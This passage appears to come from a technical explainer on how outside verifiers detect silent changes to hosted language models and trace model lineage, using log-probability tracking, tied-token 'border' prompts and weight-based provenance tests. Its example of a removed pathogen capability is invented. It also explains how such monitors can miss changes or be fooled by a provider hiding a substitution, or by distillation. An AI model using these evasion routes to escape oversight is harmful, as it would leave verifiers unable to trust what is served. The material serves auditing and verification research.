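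> *S* = (1/*n*) Σ_i | *ā*_i⁽¹⁾ − *ā*_i⁽²⁾ |

Here *ā*_i is the average log probability of token *i* in each period, and *n* is the number of different tokens seen.

The TinyChange benchmark tests how sensitive detection methods are to small changes. It makes 58 slightly altered versions of a model by full fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding random noise, each at several strengths. With ten requests before the change and ten after, log-probability tracking had an AUC of 0.915 across five small open models, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning on a single conversation.

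LoRA was much harder to detect. In a small Qwen model, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. But both used the same very low learning rate. Developers usually choose a much higher one for LoRA, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect.

The method's main weakness is availability. Of 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, only 164 returned log probabilities, or 23%. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

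Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they counted a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose users might expect the model to stay the same. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, so these detections remain unconfirmed.

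### Prompts with two tied answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get nearly the same sensitivity from text alone. Their method, B3IT, looks for border inputs, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. If the model's raw scores for the two tokens differ by *d*, the probability of the first one (ignoring all other tokens) is

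> *P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*/*τ*))

where *τ* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. At a tie, *d* = 0 and each token appears half the time. Suppose an update moves *d* to 0.05. At the ordinary temperature of 1, *P* rises only to 51%, which would take thousands of answers to detect. At a temperature of 0.01 it jumps to 99%, and a handful of answers is enough. If the tokens weren't tied to begin with, the model gives the same answer before and after a small update, and the tester learns nothing.

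Testers find border inputs by trial and error. They send many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched.

They use five border inputs, each with 50 reference answers, and send each one three times per check. Three answers to one prompt would be too few on their own. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three answers agree by chance 25% of the time, which would look like a change. For all five prompts to do so at once has a probability of only about 0.1%. The test statistic averages the total variation distance over the five prompts:

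> TV = ½ Σ_v | *p*₀(*v*) − *p*₁(*v*) |

where *p*₀(*v*) and *p*₁(*v*) are the shares of answers that begin with token *v* in the reference and in the new check.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9, and 0.87 when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. In daily runs on 53 live endpoints over 23 days, it found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirms one of them, from 29 January 2026, when the host Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion. Two more may correspond to a similar redirection of a DeepSeek model.

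The table compares model equality testing, log-probability tracking and B3IT on TinyChange, with costs calculated at GPT-4.1 prices. The AUC for B3IT comes from a larger set of models than the AUCs for the other two methods.

| Method | Needs | Answers per comparison | Cost of hourly monitoring | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text | 250 from each period | $146 a year for one answer per prompt each hour | 0.670 |
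| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 from each period | $0.14 a year for one answer each hour | 0.915 |
| B3IT | Text, and prompts with tied answers | 15, against 250 stored ones | $2.20 a year for all 15 answers each hour | 0.9 |

At 14 cents a year, log-probability tracking takes ten hours to collect ten new answers, while B3IT completes a full check every hour. A ten-hour delay hardly matters for a removal claim, so log probabilities are the better choice where a service provides them.

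### Limits of tests on answers

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues tested how well outsiders can tell when a provider has substituted a model. They trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their compressed versions, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. Ordinary benchmarks did little better. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its compressed version 77.8%. Asking a model what it was usually revealed its family and developer, but not its size or whether it was compressed.

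They also found model equality testing less powerful than Gao and colleagues had. It detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and its power fell sharply for larger models when only some of the answers came from the compressed version. Requiring identical text would cause constant false alarms. Even with the most likely word chosen at every step, commercial services' answers to 100 prompts never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model.

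Cai and colleagues conclude that no software test based on a model's answers is reliable against a provider determined to hide a substitution. Log probabilities give the strongest signal, but the provider decides whether to return them. All these tests depend on the provider handling test prompts like any other request, and only evidence such as attestation avoids that dependence. The tests are better suited to detecting honest mistakes and undisclosed updates than fraud.

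Configuration changes can make a test reject a service that still runs the right model. Miao and colleagues tried 26 altered settings on such services. Small alterations, such as a neutral system prompt, triggered a rejection in up to 31% of tests on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and much more often on some other models. Moderate ones, such as a request for answers in a particular format, triggered a rejection in at least 99% of tests on a DeepSeek model. Dima and colleagues similarly found that the tone of 3,000 book reviews shifted detectably when they added a sentence about the model's mood to the system prompt, even though they told the model to ignore it.

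For a removal verdict, these aren't really false alarms, because the verdict covers *c* as well as *w*. But the verifier can't tell from the alarm which of the two changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used model equality testing to check unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a model is being served faithfully, since the test covers only the sampled answers.

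### Testing whether one model descends from another

Change detection compares a service with its own past behavior or with a trusted reference. A verifier may also want to know whether an unfamiliar model was derived from A, or whether B started from a checkpoint saved before the capability was removed.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the weights of two models to test whether one was derived from the other. Their null hypothesis is that the two began from separate random weights. The test relies on the order of hidden units within a layer being arbitrary, since swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the output. Unit 5 of one model therefore has no special relation to unit 5 of another trained independently, whereas in a fine-tuned copy each unit usually keeps its place.

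The test matches every unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then calculates the rank correlation between the positions:

> *r* = 1 − 6 Σ_i (*π*(*i*) − *i*)² / ( *h*(*h*² − 1) )

where *h* is the number of units and *π*(*i*) is the position of the unit matched with unit *i*. Independent models give a value near 0, and a perfect match gives 1. Because every order is equally likely under the null hypothesis, the *p*-value is exact whatever data the models trained on.

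Zhu and colleagues applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on 750 billion tokens starting from its parent's weights, 250 times the 3 billion in the A-Med example. Fine-tuning on medical text would therefore be very unlikely to hide A-Med's origin from anyone who has its weights.

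A second version of the test still works if someone reorders the units or changes the architecture, though its *p*-values are no longer exact. It can also compare individual layers, and Zhu and colleagues used it to work out which layers of Llama 3.1-8B had become the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

These tests do not cover distillation. A student model trained from fresh random weights counts as independent of its teacher, even if it learned everything from the teacher's outputs. If B acquired pathogen knowledge from the older model this way, the test would correctly find no relation between their weights, and the verifier would learn nothing about whether B had that knowledge.

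Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, need only query access to the suspected descendant. They use the fact that a model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on, and that its descendants keep this pattern. Somebody who knows the order of the ancestor's training data can ask how probable the suspect finds each passage and correlate the answers with that order:

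> *φ* = *ρ*( log *p*_suspect(*x*_i), *t*_i )

where *t*_i is the time at which the ancestor saw passage *x*_i and *ρ* is the rank correlation. If the developer shuffled the data, an unrelated model has no reason to show any correlation. For more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of two families of open models, the *p*-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases.

Another version of the test works from text alone. A few hundred tokens can be enough if the tester repeats the last part of the ancestor's training with the data in a different order. Without this retraining, the tester needs several hundred thousand tokens.

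In principle, a distilled student isn't independent of its teacher's training run, because the teacher's text carries traces of that run. But the 40 descendants were fine-tuned models, so the result doesn't show whether enough of the pattern would remain in a distilled student to be detected.

| Test | What the tester needs | Fine-tuned descendants | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching hidden units | Both models' weights | Detected, even after very long training | Counted as independent |
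| Correlation with training order | The ancestor's training order and the suspect's token probabilities or estimates of them | Detected in most cases | Not established |
| Similarity of answers | Text from both models | Unreliable | Unreliable |

Similar answers don't reliably show that one model was derived from another. When Gao and colleagues measured the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between 13 models, those from the same family usually clustered together, but some generations of GPT models did not. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independently trained models with similar training data can behave more alike than a model and its descendant. Two models might therefore resemble each other only because both learned from the same web pages.

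Pairwise tests on weights produce a more reliable family tree, but they show only that two models are related, not which came first. Suppose the developer made model A by unlearning pathogen knowledge from a checkpoint, then built model B from either A or the checkpoint. All three models would test as related. A test based on the order of training data could identify B's origin, because it also works for a single phase of training. If the probabilities B assigns to data from a phase that only A went through correlate with the order of that data, B descends from A. Nobody appears to have tried this on an unlearned model, and a short unlearning phase may leave too faint a trace to detect.

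### Why a detected change isn't a restored capability

None of these tests measures a model's knowledge of pathogens. Log-probability tracking can flag a change after one step of training on an ordinary conversation, or after the provider moves the model to new chips. Neither event is likely to restore much hazardous knowledge.

Missing a real change is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Suppose the provider connects A to a library of scientific papers, which the system searches only for scientific questions. The model's response to "x" would stay the same, so the monitor would report no change, although users could now get the missing facts. The same would happen if a router began sending biology questions to a model that still has the knowledge. A monitor for a removal claim should therefore include prompts on harmless biology as well as arbitrary ones.

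The size of a change in a model's answers is also a poor guide to how much its ability has changed. On a programming test, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two sources' answers accounted for only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap (*R*² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart even though both sources got almost everything wrong, because their wrong answers differed. Likewise, if a model lacks pathogen knowledge, an update could change most of its answers to pathogen questions without giving it any of that knowledge.

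The MMD can be turned into a measure of accuracy. If *k* compares only whether answers are correct, the MMD for each question becomes

> (*a*₀ − *a*₁)²

where *a*₀ and *a*₁ are the shares of correct answers before and after. This no longer detects every change, only those that affect accuracy. It also needs the hazardous questions themselves, and because the difference is squared, the verifier has to look at the scores to see whether the model got better or worse. At that point, change detection has become a capability test.

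Tests of whether one model was derived from another have the same limit. Knowing that A-Med was derived from A doesn't tell us what A-Med learned from its medical corpus, and a model unrelated to any earlier one may have learned about pathogens from the web.

### An alarm for A.1

A verifier can still use monitoring to decide when to run the capability test. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a cheap first check that triggers a closer investigation. Their 37 suspected changes came from 42.8 years of combined observation, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. At that rate, re-testing after every alarm would add little work.

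In the invented example, the verifier found five border inputs while evaluating A and stored 50 answers to each. Each input has two possible answers, so its distance is the change in the first answer's share. The developer then replaces A with A.1 under the same name without telling anyone.

| Prompt | First answer's share in A | Day before the update | Distance | Day after the update | Distance |
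|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 2 of 3 | 0.13 | 3 of 3 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 60% | 1 of 3 | 0.27 | 0 of 3 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 50% | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 70% | 3 of 3 | 0.30 | 0 of 3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 44% | 1 of 3 | 0.11 | 3 of 3 | 0.56 |
| Average | | | 0.19 | | 0.56 |

If nothing had changed, all five prompts would give three identical answers on only about 0.2% of days. The average stays above 0.5 for four days, which meets the rule the verifier took from the B3IT experiment. The verifier now knows that the service no longer behaves like the one they tested, so they suspend the verdict on what it serves, but the verdict on A itself still stands.

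They ask the developer what changed and, without waiting for a reply, run the hazardous biology questions on the service. Model A had scored 32% on these questions, below the 45% threshold. If the developer had filtered A's training data, a score of 33% would be plausible after a general update. If the developer had used NPO, the score could be 53%, as it was for Fan and colleagues' Qwen model after training on film reviews. The alarm could look the same in both cases, and only the biology questions can distinguish them.

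If A was filtered, a score of 33% could provisionally restore the verdict, as in the register entry for A.1. If A was unlearned, the verifier would still need the deeper access described earlier, which an ordinary customer account may not provide.

The verifier also has to search for new border inputs straight away, because the old prompts now get the same answer every time and would probably miss the next small update.
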